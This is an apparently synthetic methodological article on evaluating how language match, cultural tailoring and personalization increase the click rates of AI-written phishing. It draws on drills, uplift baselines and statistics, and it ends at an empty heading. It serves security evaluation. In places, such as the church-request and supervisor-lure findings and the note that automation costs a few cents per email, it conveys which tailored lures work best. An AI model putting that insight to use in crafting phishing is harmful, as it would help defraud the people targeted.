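# Measuring how much language and cultural tailoring boosts AI social engineering

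## Phishing tests, tailored messages and uplift

Social engineering means deceiving a person into an action that helps an attacker, such as opening a link, giving away a password or sending money. One definition in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the attacker does this by gaining the victim's confidence and trust. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually email. Attackers send most of it in bulk, with the same text going to thousands of inboxes. Spear phishing is written for one particular recipient.

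The story and request in a phishing message make up its lure. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written phishing text, divides a phishing message into an invented situation, an action the reader is meant to take, cues that push the reader to take it, and the link or file that makes the action possible. In a fake parcel notice, the situation is a parcel stuck at a depot, the action is confirming an address, and the cue is a deadline.

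Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can tailor a phishing message to the recipient's language, customs and personal circumstances. Experiments are needed to measure how much each of these increases the share of people who fall for the message, and they are usually run within an organisation's own phishing drills.

### How a drill works

In a simulated phishing campaign, an organisation sends harmless phishing messages to its own staff, to train them or to measure how they respond. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran one with 7,741 employees of a German university for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Employees first received a briefing email that announced the exercise without giving dates, with a link to training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. The phishing emails began a week later and went out over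 two weeks, always in working hours. The university had set its spam filter to let them through. Anyone who clicked landed on a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise and how to recognise future phishing emails. Everyone received a debriefing a week after the last phishing email.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) tested 14,733 employees of a large company with eight simulated phishing emails each over 15 months. Employees knew that the company held occasional drills, but nobody told them about this one, before or after. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for an email, and the other half did not.

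Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that the briefing the university required made people more alert, so their click rates are probably lower than an unannounced attack would get. Comparing two groups in the same campaign is more reliable because both got the same warning. The warning could still skew the comparison, since a warned reader may catch a generic password-reset email more easily than one that mentions their own work.

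### What the logs record

A phishing drill can count messages sent, delivered, opened, clicked and reported, as well as how many people typed something into the linked page. Some of these counts are much more reliable than others.

Email opens are the weakest measure. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, describe the usual way of tracking them. Each email contains a tiny image stored on the campaign's server, and the server logs an open when the reader's mail program fetches the image. If the program blocks images, a real open goes unrecorded. Some mail services also fetch images and follow links before anyone has seen the message, which produces false opens and even false clicks. Zhuo and colleagues removed events that came from the network addresses of hosting companies. Clicks are more reliable than opens because each recipient's link carries its own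 code.

Data entry is closer to what a password thief wants, but it is still an imprecise measure. The company that Lain and colleagues studied did not store the passwords people typed or check whether they were correct, so a suspicious employee who typed nonsense would count as a victim.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at a large research university, with records for nearly every stage. Their figures and the company's look like this:

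| | Lain and colleagues, company | Hydari and colleagues, university |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 117,864 | 192,840 |
| Opened | not recorded | 35.15% |
| Clicked | 5.67% | 12.47% |
| Went further | 4.14% (entered data, or let an attached file run code) | 2.99% (entered login details) |
| Reported | 9.36% | 5.62% |

The university logged opens and login details only in some campaigns, so those two rates in the right-hand column are based on different sets of messages from the click rate. The column therefore doesn't show that a quarter of clickers gave up their login. At the company, 73% of clicks did lead to the dangerous action. Reports can overlap with clicks, because a person can click, have second thoughts and report the email a minute later. Hydari and colleagues count an email as safely handled only if the recipient reported it without clicking.

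A click rate is clicks divided by messages, but sources differ on which messages to count. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, divide by the number of people who were sent the email. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) argues for dividing by the number who opened it, because someone who never checked their inbox never saw the warning being tested. In Zhuo and colleagues' campaign, between two and three thousand people opened the 12,639 emails sent, so dividing by people who opened them would make the click rate four to six times higher.

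A subject line in the reader's own language may get more people to open a tailored email, and dividing by the number of opens leaves out that part of the effect.

Czybik and colleagues' study is careful, but it mixes denominators. They state that they divide clicks by delivered emails, and they do so for the generic messages, where AI-written emails got 65 clicks from 1,735 delivered, or 3.7%. But the headline 10.0% for AI-written spear phishing is 330 clicks divided by 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the 3,177 delivered would give 10.4%. The choice of denominator has a larger effect on the comparison between the two, because a fifth of the generic emails never arrived. The spear phishing click rate was 2.8 times that of the generic AI emails per message delivered and 3.3 times per message sent.

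It is also easy to confuse the share of messages that get a click with the share of people who click. At the company, 5.67% of messages got a click, but 32.1% of employees clicked at least once over the eight emails. From here on, "click rate" means the share of messages that got a click.

### Why a click is not yet a loss

For an attack that aims at passwords, the chance that a message sent ends in a loss is a product of steps (the bar reads "given"):

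P(loss) = P(delivered) × P(click | delivered) × P(data entered | click) × P(loss | data entered)

A drill that bypasses the spam filter sets the first factor, delivery, close to 1, and it doesn't measure the last factor. Both can be small in a real attack. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an attack on a financial company in which the emails carried malware disguised as an invoice. Attackers sent 1,800 emails, and the filter stopped 1,750. Of the 50 that reached an inbox, recipients clicked on 14. The malware failed to run on 13 of those machines because they were up to date. It installed itself on one, and the company detected and blocked its attempt to contact its operator. The click rate was 28% of delivered messages, or 0.8% of those sent, and the loss was a few hours spent cleaning one computer.

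A stolen password is also not enough to get into an account that requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone. One employee's early report can protect everyone who hasn't read the email yet. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports could expose a new campaign within minutes of its launch.

Clicks can still be useful for comparing two messages. But a 50% rise in clicks means a 50% rise in losses only if the other factors stay the same, and tailoring could plausibly change them. For instance, a filter may be worse at catching phishing in a language with few speakers. Someone who clicked because the email named their project may be more willing to type a password than someone who clicked out of curiosity.

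### The three kinds of tailoring

Take a harmless message, a notice about a staff picnic.

"Tailoring" covers language match, cultural fit and personalization. Language match means writing the message in the recipient's first or everyday language, so a colleague who speaks Tagalog at home gets an event notice in Tagalog. Cultural fit means matching the message to the recipient's culture. On the surface, that might mean mentioning food people there eat and choosing a date that avoids a religious holiday. At a deeper level, the notice might present attending as a duty to the team rather than a personal treat, for readers who think in those terms. Personalization means adding facts about the individual, such as by thanking the recipient for running last year's raffle.

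A single message can carry all of them, and real spear phishing often will, so measuring what each one adds requires varying them separately. NPSA's *Don't take the bait* (2017), a short guide to phishing drills from the UK's National Protective Security Authority and the University of Bath, advises changing only one aspect of the email at a time. That is the right starting point, but it cannot reveal an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, if the local language adds a lot to a plea for help and nothing to a parcel notice, a test that uses only parcel notices will not detect the language's effect.

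Matching the target's language used to require a fluent writer. Dawkins and Jacobs list 23 cues for rating how hard an email is to recognise as phishing, starting with spelling and grammar mistakes, which attackers writing in a foreign language tended to make. In smaller languages, the barrier was high enough that people came to rely on it. The University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (2025) summarises a drill among 2,000 government workers in a Pacific island nation, many of whom said they trusted emails in their own language more because they assumed scammers wouldn't use it.

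Making a message fit the local culture took local knowledge, which is harder to buy than a translation. Someone had to know which requests seem normal there and who would usually make them.

*Devicing and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes manual spear phishing as slow work that required gathering intelligence on each target. In a study by Czybik and colleagues, a senior researcher spent five minutes looking up each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each one, a total of 11 hours and 40 minutes. At that pace, the 3,310 people in the AI group would have taken about 386 hours. Instead, a chain of freely available language models did the searching, summarising and writing automatically, at around three cents an email.

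Language models have made it easier to tailor a message to its target's language, culture and personal details. They write fluently in many languages, have been trained on many examples of how people in different places address one another, and can turn a web page about a stranger into a paragraph addressed to that person. Their tailoring may not work as well as a human's, because a model may rely on a cultural stereotype or use a fact about someone else with the same name.

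### Uplift and how to express it

Uplift is the increase in success that AI gives an attacker over a stated baseline, which is the message or attacker used for comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as what a frontier model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They rightly point out that tests in which experts try to coax harmful output from a model rarely include a group working without AI.

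The measured uplift can depend on the baseline. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. Fully automated AI emails and emails by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for control emails. The uplift from the AI emails was therefore 42 percentage points over the control emails and zero over the experts' emails.

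Once the baseline is fixed, there are still three common ways to compare the two rates. Suppose 1,000 people receive a plain message and 40 click, while another 1,000 receive a tailored version and 60 click.

The risk difference is 6% minus 4%, which is 2 percentage points, or 20 extra clicks per 1,000 messages. The risk ratio is 6% divided by 4%, or 1.5. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where the odds are the number of people who clicked divided by the number who didn't. Here it is 60/940 divided by 40/960, or about 1.53.

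At low click rates the risk ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal, because almost nobody clicks and the numbers of non-clickers, 940 and 960, are close. At high click rates the two ratios differ widely. For the AI and control emails of Heiding and colleagues, the risk ratio is 4.5 and the odds ratio is 8.6, so reading the odds ratio as "8.6 times as likely to click" nearly doubles the effect. This mistake is easy to make because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios by default.

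Researchers studying AI risk tend to prefer the risk ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" the same way, as the probability of a successful attack with AI over the baseline probability. A ratio is easy to understand and allows comparison between quite different tasks, but it hides the baseline rate. A rise from 4% to 6% and a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% both give a ratio of 1.5, though the first means ten times as many additional victims. If nobody in the baseline group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that AI has made something newly possible, which is sensible for synthesising a virus. In a phishing test with 50 people per group, however, it may just be chance that nobody fell for the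 plain email. Reporting both raw rates and the difference between them avoids most of these problems.

### Doing what a message asks is not changing one's mind

Phishing studies measure compliance, meaning whether the recipient did what the sender asked. Studies count different actions as compliance, such as clicking a link, typing a password or making a payment, so a result means little without knowing which action was counted. Most research on AI persuasion instead measures opinion. Participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after reading an argument or talking to a chatbot.

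*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured AI's effects on both attitudes and behaviour, and found no correlation between the two effects. AI persuasion raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The persuasion strategies tested differed widely in their effect on support for the petition, from 0.02 to 0.25 standardised units, and some did not significantly change attitudes. Their effects on signing were much closer together, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points.

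*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers from a British firm. The AI was better at changing opinions, and its advantage carried over to money. People who talked to the AI gave away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because AI can beat humans at both tasks even if the techniques that best change minds are not the ones that best get people to act.

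Phishing differs from an opinion survey even more than the petition and charity requests do. Those requests were open, and the participants knew what they were agreeing to. A phishing email only has to convince the reader that it is probably routine, and the reader may give it only a few seconds. If a study finds that arguments in people's own language shift their views on tax policy, that is a reason to test language match in phishing, but it doesn't measure the effect on clicks.

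## Choosing what the tailored message is compared with

How much AI tailoring helps an attacker depends on what the attacker would have sent otherwise. Take an invented drill at a company where most staff speak a language other than English at home. The human writer is fluent in both languages and works from the same brief as the AI. These are the shares of recipients who click:

| Message | Human writer | AI |
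|---|---|---|
| Generic, in English | 4% | 4% |
| Generic, in the recipient's own language | 7% | 7% |
| Own language plus personal details | not tested | 12% |

People click on the AI's email as often as the human's when the content is the same, so AI authorship adds nothing to the click rate. In the AI column, using the recipient's own language adds 3 percentage points, and including personal details adds another 5.

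Suppose an attacker writes only English and can't afford a translator. Without AI, the best email this attacker could send was the generic English one, which had a 4% click rate. With AI, it is the one with a 12% click rate, so the uplift is 8 points, or three times the clicks. For an attacker who already employed a translator, the uplift is 5 points. We can't calculate the uplift from the table for a well-funded group that already paid people to research each target and write in the right language, because nobody tested a human-written email with personal details. If that email also got 12%, AI would save the group money but wouldn't win it more clicks per message.

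So a model that writes no better than a person can still triple an attacker's success. The claims "AI phishing is no better than human phishing" and "AI triples the click rate" could both be accurate for this drill, depending on what the AI message is compared with.

### What each baseline measures

Comparing a tailored email with a generic one measures the effect of tailoring. An organisation needs that figure to know how much worse its staff will do against tailored emails than against the bulk phishing they usually see. The comparison only works if the same author writes both emails.

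*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes personalization as a decisive factor in AI persuasion, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. In that experiment, GPT-4 with personal data about the people it was talking to had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without the data. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the persuader changed too. Isolating it requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data, and the experiment included both conditions.

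Comparing the AI's message with one written by a human who has the same facts measures how well the AI writes. This is useful for tracking whether models have overtaken people, but human writers vary widely. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites one study in which GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than those of experts such as political consultants, and another in which Claude 3 Opus only matched laypeople. The difference probably comes from the studies' topics and tasks rather than from laypeople writing more persuasively than consultants, so a result against one group of humans doesn't carry over to another.

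Older machine translation is the right baseline for measuring what language models add to the tools attackers already had. In the invented drill, suppose a free translation service from before language models would have produced an own-language email that 6% of recipients click. An attacker without a translator could then already have reached 6% rather than 4%, so the uplift from the full AI email falls from 8 points to 6, and the uplift from language alone falls from 3 points to 1. The gap between old and new translation is probably widest in languages with few speakers, where the older tools had little text to learn from.

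The last baseline is what this attacker could have sent before AI, and it matters most for estimating risk. Using it requires an explicit assumption about the attacker. AI may add little for someone after a chief executive's password, who could always spend an afternoon on one email, but it may add more for someone writing to ten thousand clerks, who could not spend that long on each.

### A factorial design

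All of these comparisons can come from one experiment with a factorial design, which varies the author, the language, the cultural fit and the personalization separately. With two settings for each factor, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the message, and each recipient gets one at random.

Write p(a, L, C, P) for the share of recipients who comply. Here a is the author, human or AI, and L, C and P are 1 if the message has language match, cultural fit or personalization and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

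Effect of tailoring = p(a, L, C, P) − p(a, 0, 0, 0), with the same author a in both terms

Effect of AI authorship = p(AI, L, C, P) − p(human, L, C, P), with the same content in both terms

Uplift at budget b = (highest p affordable with AI at b) − (highest p affordable without AI at b)

The budget b is the money and time the attacker can spend per message. The number of messages they can send is calculated separately. An attacker with AI can still write by hand, so if they know which messages work, uplift at a given budget is never below zero, even though the effect of AI authorship can be negative.

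For the attacker who could afford only generic English, the formulas fit together like this:

p(AI, 1, 0, 1) − p(human, 0, 0, 0) = [p(AI, 0, 0, 0) − p(human, 0, 0, 0)] + [p(AI, 1, 0, 1) − p(AI, 0, 0, 0)]

12 − 4 = (4 − 4) + (12 − 4)

The first bracket is AI authorship, worth nothing, and the second is tailoring, worth all 8 points.

The invented drill also has no English email with personal details, so it can't show whether language and details interact. If that email got 9%, the details would add 5 points in either language and there would be no interaction. If it got 5%, the details would add 1 point in English and 5 in the recipient's own language.

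Even with sixteen versions, every recipient counts towards every main comparison. With 8,000 recipients, only 500 get each version, but 4,000 get a message in their own language and 4,000 get one in English. Measuring interactions takes far more people, and an evaluator who can't get them may have to drop some versions. It is better to decide beforehand which questions can go unanswered, and drop versions accordingly, than to discover the gap afterwards.

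Small factorial tests are often inconclusive. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested GPT-4 and the V-Triad, a manual method for writing phishing emails, separately and together on 112 people. Generic control emails got 19–28% of recipients to click, GPT-4 alone 30–44%, the manual method alone 69–79%, and the two together 43–81%. With about 28 people in each group, the last range is too wide to show whether GPT-4 made the manual emails better or worse. The manual method alone clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Three years later, Heiding and colleagues found that fully automated AI emails did as well as those by human experts, and that a human helping the AI raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%. The two studies differ in more than the model, but results about AI authorship clearly need to be reported with a date and a model name.

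### AI and human authors with the same content

The best-documented large trial of authorship alone is by Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*. Lateral phishing comes from an account inside the organisation that an attacker has taken over. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three prompts, and a large university's security team sent the results to 9,129 employees. Each employee got one email, with these results as a share of recipients:

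| Lure and apparent sender | Clicked: human | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: human | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional development, from a supervisor | 21.67% | 21.34% | 10.64% | 11.07% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse, from a university address | 6.66% | 10.34% | 2.51% | 4.19% |
| Job offer, from an unfamiliar colleague | 4.47% | 4.84% | 1.18% | 0.93% |
| All three | 10.92% | 12.15% | 4.77% | 5.38% |

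Overall, the click rate for GPT-4's emails was 1.2 percentage points higher than for the human-written emails. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from −0.1 to 2.5 points, so the true difference could be zero or as large as a fifth of the human click rate. Bethany and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic is 1.84, below the 1.96 that a standard two-sided test requires.

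The author made a clear difference to clicks and data entry only for the eclipse email. Each author wrote just one eclipse email, so I shouldn't read much into that difference.

A trial with only one email per author can't show whether AI writes better eclipse emails or whether one email just happened to be better than the other. Drawing conclusions about AI authorship in general requires many emails from each author.

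The researchers also lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, degree of personalization and urgency. This is the right way to hold content equal, but it also removes any advantage the professional might have had in choosing those features.

The choice of lure affected click rates far more than whether an AI or a human wrote the email. With AI and human emails combined, 21.5% of recipients clicked on the supervisor's email and 4.7% on the job offer, a ratio of 4.6. The ratio between the AI and human click rates was 1.1. An evaluation that gives the AI one lure and the human another will therefore mostly measure the difference between the lures.

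Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, ran a larger trial of AI-written phishing without personalization, with 36,699 recipients. Czybik and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and that the AI emails beat traditional ones in some cases. The 30% rate alone is weak evidence about the effect of AI authorship, since staff at those companies might have clicked on a human's email just as often. The AI emails' advantage in only some cases is consistent with the results at Bethany and colleagues' university, where AI did better on one lure of three. In Czybik and colleagues' own drill, generic emails also did about equally well whether AI or humans wrote them.

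Research on persuasion supports the same conclusion, at least for older models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so any average advantage for either side was small.

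The results behind that average vary a lot. About 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so AI probably did win in some settings and lose in others. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by AI model, topic and whether the AI held a conversation or sent one message. But they fitted six coefficients to twelve results, and the fit implied that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models. They sensibly warn that their statistical model may be fitting noise.

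The meta-analysis is also a weak guide to phishing with current models. Its search ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Only one used personalization, and only one measured behaviour rather than attitudes or intentions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 comparison with professional fundraisers, found a clear AI advantage. The zero in the first two rows of the invented table therefore fairly summarizes the older trials, but an evaluator testing a new model should measure that value again.

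### The best single message

A generic baseline can be weak or strong, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose half of a company's staff work in sales and half in accounts, and an attacker has two emails:

| | Sales | Accounts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Email B | 4% | 8% | 6% |

Sending each department the email that works better there gets 9% of staff to click, compared with 8% when everyone gets email A and 7% on average when an email is picked at random. Tailoring therefore adds 1 point over sending everyone email A. The gain over random choice is 2 points, but half of it comes from dropping the weaker email, which doesn't require knowing which department anyone works in.

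In general, let p(m, g) be the click rate of message m in group g, and w(g) that group's share of recipients. The gain from matching messages to groups is:

Σ w(g) × max over m of p(m, g) − max over m of [Σ w(g) × p(m, g)]

The sums run over the groups. The gain is zero whenever one message is the best in every group. For example, if only 5% of accounts staff clicked on email B, email A would have the higher click rate in both departments, and matching emails to departments would gain nothing. The "tailored" campaign would still look 1.75 points better than a randomly chosen email.

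Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested this with political video ads in 2022, as MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023). Microtargeting means choosing messages by people's personal characteristics. The researchers first showed many ads to more than 23,000 people to learn which worked on whom. They then showed over 5,000 new participants the best ad from that round, a random ad, or an ad that a statistical model picked to suit them, while a control group saw only basic information. Picking the ad by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad, but using more attributes added nothing.

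*Political micro-targeting*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that in a second experiment, which covered several issues, targeting did no better than one good pretested ad but clearly beat sending out ads with no pretesting. Researchers who had run only the comparison with untested ads would have reported that targeting worked.

When AI writes the text, tailored messages can be less persuasive than the best single untailored message. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages on four political issues, using up to nine facts about each reader. On average, tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.83 percentage points, an untailored message by 6.20, and messages tailored to the wrong attributes by 3.12. The overall gap between tailored and untailored messages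 could be due to chance. On support for NATO, the shifts were 5.62 points for tailored messages, 8.37 for untailored and 0.96 for mismatched, so tailoring looked nearly 5 points better than a mismatched message but nearly 3 points worse than an untailored one. They suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced groups to stereotypes that put readers off.

Studies that compare tailored messages with a strong untailored one generally find that tailoring adds little. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that a strong generic AI message often persuades nearly as well as a personalized one, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no evidence that customized messages beat a single generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found gains from personalization, but they were small compared with those from larger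 models and from further training after a model's initial training on text.

Tailoring may add more to phishing than to political persuasion. A good argument about NATO can work on most readers, but a request from a supervisor works best on someone who is expecting it. Some of the employees who entered data in Bethany and colleagues' trial said they had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. An attacker who knew about such conversations could deliberately send messages that matched them.

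But generic phishing emails also vary enormously in how well they work, so the choice of baseline matters at least as much. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed over 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organisations and found substantial differences in success between scenarios. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Only 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the vacation policy, as UC San Diego reported in *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. A tailored email with a 15% click rate would look about eight times as effective as the password email and about half as effective as the vacation email.

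The best single message is also a realistic baseline for a bulk attacker, who can count clicks and keep the email that gets the most. To find it, an evaluator can pretest several generic emails on one random group of staff, then send the winner and the tailored version to a fresh group. The evaluator needs a fresh group because the winner's lead in the pretest is usually partly luck, so reusing its pretest score would set the baseline too high and make tailoring look weaker than it is.

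## Testing the effect of the recipient's own language

Language is the easiest kind of tailoring to test separately. An evaluator can write one message, translate it, and send each version to a random half of the same staff, keeping the request and the sender the same. If everyone reads both languages well, any difference in clicks comes from the choice of language rather than from difficulty reading English. Attackers can benefit from both effects, but they are distinct, because someone who deletes an English email without reading it hasn't judged whether it is convincing.

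### A trial with government staff in Melanesia

The most informative trial took place in Melanesia, the group of southwest Pacific islands that includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea. For *Language as Lure*, Spero, Seow and colleagues (2025) worked with the IT department of an unnamed national government there. Each month for four months, 2,000 employees, all competent in both English and the national language, received a simulated phishing email in one of the two. The researchers recorded who opened each email and who clicked. This is the trial in which many staff said they hadn't expected scammers to use their language.

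The study used four lures, each in both languages. Two of the researchers describe them in the University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* (2025). Two of the emails seemed to come from individuals, one asking the reader to check a budget document and the other to look over a church agenda before Sunday's meeting. The other two, a parcel notice and an airline's offer of cheap fares, seemed to come from companies.

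The church request in the national language did best. More than 30% of recipients clicked on it, over twice the rate for the English version, according to the University of Auckland, so language added at least 15 percentage points. The researchers sent four emails to each of 2,000 people, or about 1,000 emails for each of the eight versions if they split them evenly. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

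Spero and colleagues found that the national language brought more clicks for the personal requests but not for the company emails. In terms of the click rate p, that is an interaction between language and lure:

Interaction = [p(own language, personal) − p(English, personal)] − [p(own language, company) − p(English, company)]

An evaluator should test this quantity directly. Finding a significant gain for one kind of lure and no significant gain for the other is not enough, because the second test may have missed a small effect. If only 1% of people clicked on an English parcel notice and translation doubled that to 2%, a trial with 1,000 people per version would miss the doubling more than half the time. Translation would then have had a similar effect on both kinds of lure as a ratio, but a very different effect in percentage points.

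It is also hard to say which feature of the personal requests mattered. Both asked for help, came from a person, and concerned a document that the reader might plausibly have been expecting, while the company emails had none of these features. If a delivery company normally writes to its customers in English, a notice in the national language could also look slightly odd. "Personal request" is a reasonable label for the difference, but with only two lures of each kind, other labels would fit as well.

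The researchers' article has AI in its headline, but they write that they created the emails themselves, and they mention AI only as a tool of real scammers. The trial therefore measured the effect of language match. To measure AI uplift, an evaluator would add a version in which a model writes the national-language text. The quality of that text could matter a lot. One participant said they clicked because the email's "correct" national language made them assume a friend or relative had sent it. A model that makes mistakes in a language with few speakers might lose much of the gain from matching the recipient's language.

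Comments like that one can suggest explanations but are weak evidence for them. They came from a survey on the page that opened when people clicked the link, so everyone who answered had just learned that the email was fake and had some reason to justify the mistake. Some blamed the government's filters for letting the email through, and many said they had wanted to help. People who read the email but didn't click never saw the survey, and some of them may also have noticed the language and found it suspicious.

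The survey page also explained the exercise, so someone who fell for a national-language email in the first month learned that such emails can be fake and was probably more careful with the next one. This would tend to shrink the measured effect of language over time. Evaluators who copy the design could report the first month separately, since nobody had yet seen the page when those emails arrived.

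### Drills in multinational companies

*Phishing susceptibility rate for multinational organizations* (Purhonen, 2023) reports a second workplace experiment, in which phishing emails also succeeded more often in employees' local language than in English. The company's security staff already suspected that language made a difference. Employees received five simulated phishing emails in either English or their local language. Some emails only tried to get a click, while others led to a fake login page.

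This makes it less likely that the Melanesian result depends entirely on local customs, since a multinational's staff live in many countries. But the thesis counts recipients as susceptible if they clicked or, for the login emails, if they gave their credentials. Emails that needed only a click succeeded more often because they required less of the recipient. An evaluator should therefore compare languages separately for each type of email, or at least check that both languages had the same mix of types.

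In multinational drills, the effect of language can also be hard to separate from differences between countries. Suppose a company sends English emails mainly to its Dutch office and local-language emails mainly to its Brazilian office. A higher click rate in Brazil might come from the language, the workload there, or less experience with phishing drills. Randomising the language within each office avoids this problem.

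Timing can mislead in a similar way. If an organisation sends a phishing email in Arabic in March, trains all staff in April and sends an English one in May, fewer people may click in May because of the change in language, the training or their memory of the March email. Sending the Arabic email to a random half of the staff and the English one to the other half on the same day removes this problem at no extra cost.

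Records from ordinary drills can't replace such an experiment. *Using Phishing Simulation Testing to Analyse and Improve Efficacy of Security Awareness* (Smyth, 2024) analysed drills at two related healthcare consulting companies, one with about 10,000 employees and one with fewer than 900. In two of the drills, failure rates varied with the language setting of employees' security training. That setting probably correlates with country, office and job, any of which could affect clicks. The result compares different groups of employees, so it doesn't show how the same employees would respond if an attacker changed the email's language.

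### Where the recipient's language may not help

Research on second-language readers seems to point in several directions, partly because the studies asked different questions.

The first result suggests that phishing works better in the recipient's own language. Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2021), in *Why They Ignore English Emails*, studied 862 non-native English speakers and found that many of them ignored English emails. The German and South Korean participants generally followed the instructions in emails in their own languages without inspecting them carefully. An English phishing email is unlikely to persuade people who ignore it, so even an ordinary translation could get many more clicks.

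Recording opens helps to identify this kind of gain, even though the data on opens is unreliable. Suppose 40% of recipients in a drill open the English email and 30% of those click, for an overall click rate of 12%. If 60% open the translated email and 30% of those click, the overall rate rises to 18%, entirely because more people opened the email. Translating the subject line alone could produce this result. If instead 40% open the translated email and 45% of those click, the overall rate is also 18%, but all of the gain comes from what happens after opening.

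In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues (2025) showed 400 US residents simulated emails that were phishing, legitimate or ambiguous. Fluent speakers of English as a second language were at lower risk than native English speakers, and they were wary of emails in their native language. These findings seem to contradict the field trials.

The lower risk among second-language speakers comes from comparing them with native speakers. Nobody can randomly assign a native language, so the two groups may also differ in education, work or how often they have met fraud. The lower risk would also fit with language matching being effective if these people are careful because they are reading in a second language, since an email in their first language would remove that protection.

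Their wariness is the stronger reason for doubt. Someone who speaks Polish at home in Chicago probably gets little official mail in Polish, so a Polish email from an American bank stands out. Translating the email could therefore lower the click rate, even though the reader understands it. Comparing these residents' click rates on English and native-language versions of the same email would test this.

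*Linguistic Hooks* (Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues, 2026) examined how language triggers affect African refugees and students, using workshops with 48 refugees followed by a phishing study with three groups. The refugees hardly engaged with the phishing emails, which left little response to measure. Low engagement doesn't show that language makes no difference, because one person's click can change the result substantially. If 1 person in 50 clicks on an English email and 2 in 50 click on a translated one, the rate has doubled because of a single person. Low engagement also doesn't show that refugees are good at spotting phishing, since some may rarely use email. They might respond differently to a text message or a phone call.

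### A test with AI voices

Ray, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Ethnicity on Susceptibility to Voice Phishing*, used an AI voice generator to make phone messages that varied in accent but were all in English. The messages were about a parcel or a new card for Medicare, the US health insurance program mostly for people over 65. They recruited 140 people online, 35 each with English, Hindi, Spanish or Chinese as a first language. Participants heard one message in an American accent and one in the accent of their first language, then rated how likely they were to give their credit card details.

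Spanish speakers were 23.7% more susceptible to the American accent, and Chinese speakers were 8.7% more susceptible to it. But Hindi speakers were 11.2% more likely to share card details when the voice had a Hindi accent. The authors don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases, so the figures are hard to use.

The results also call for caution because the participants were 33 years old on average and none was over 62, so most had no reason to expect a Medicare card. The study also measured only what they said they would do. The statistics are hard to interpret too. The main analysis relies on correlations between responses to the two accents, which can be close to perfect even when one accent gets consistently higher ratings. In a separate analysis of willingness to share card details, only the Hindi speakers' result was significant, which is hard to reconcile with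 the general preference for an American accent in the paper's abstract.

A few participants recognised the voices as AI and distrusted them for that reason. If the generator's Spanish accent was less natural than its American one, some of the apparent effect of accent was due to voice quality. AI voices have improved since 2023, so the same test could well give a different result today. The comparison also omits calls to Spanish speakers in Spanish, the most obvious form of language match.

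### Why the recipient's own language might work

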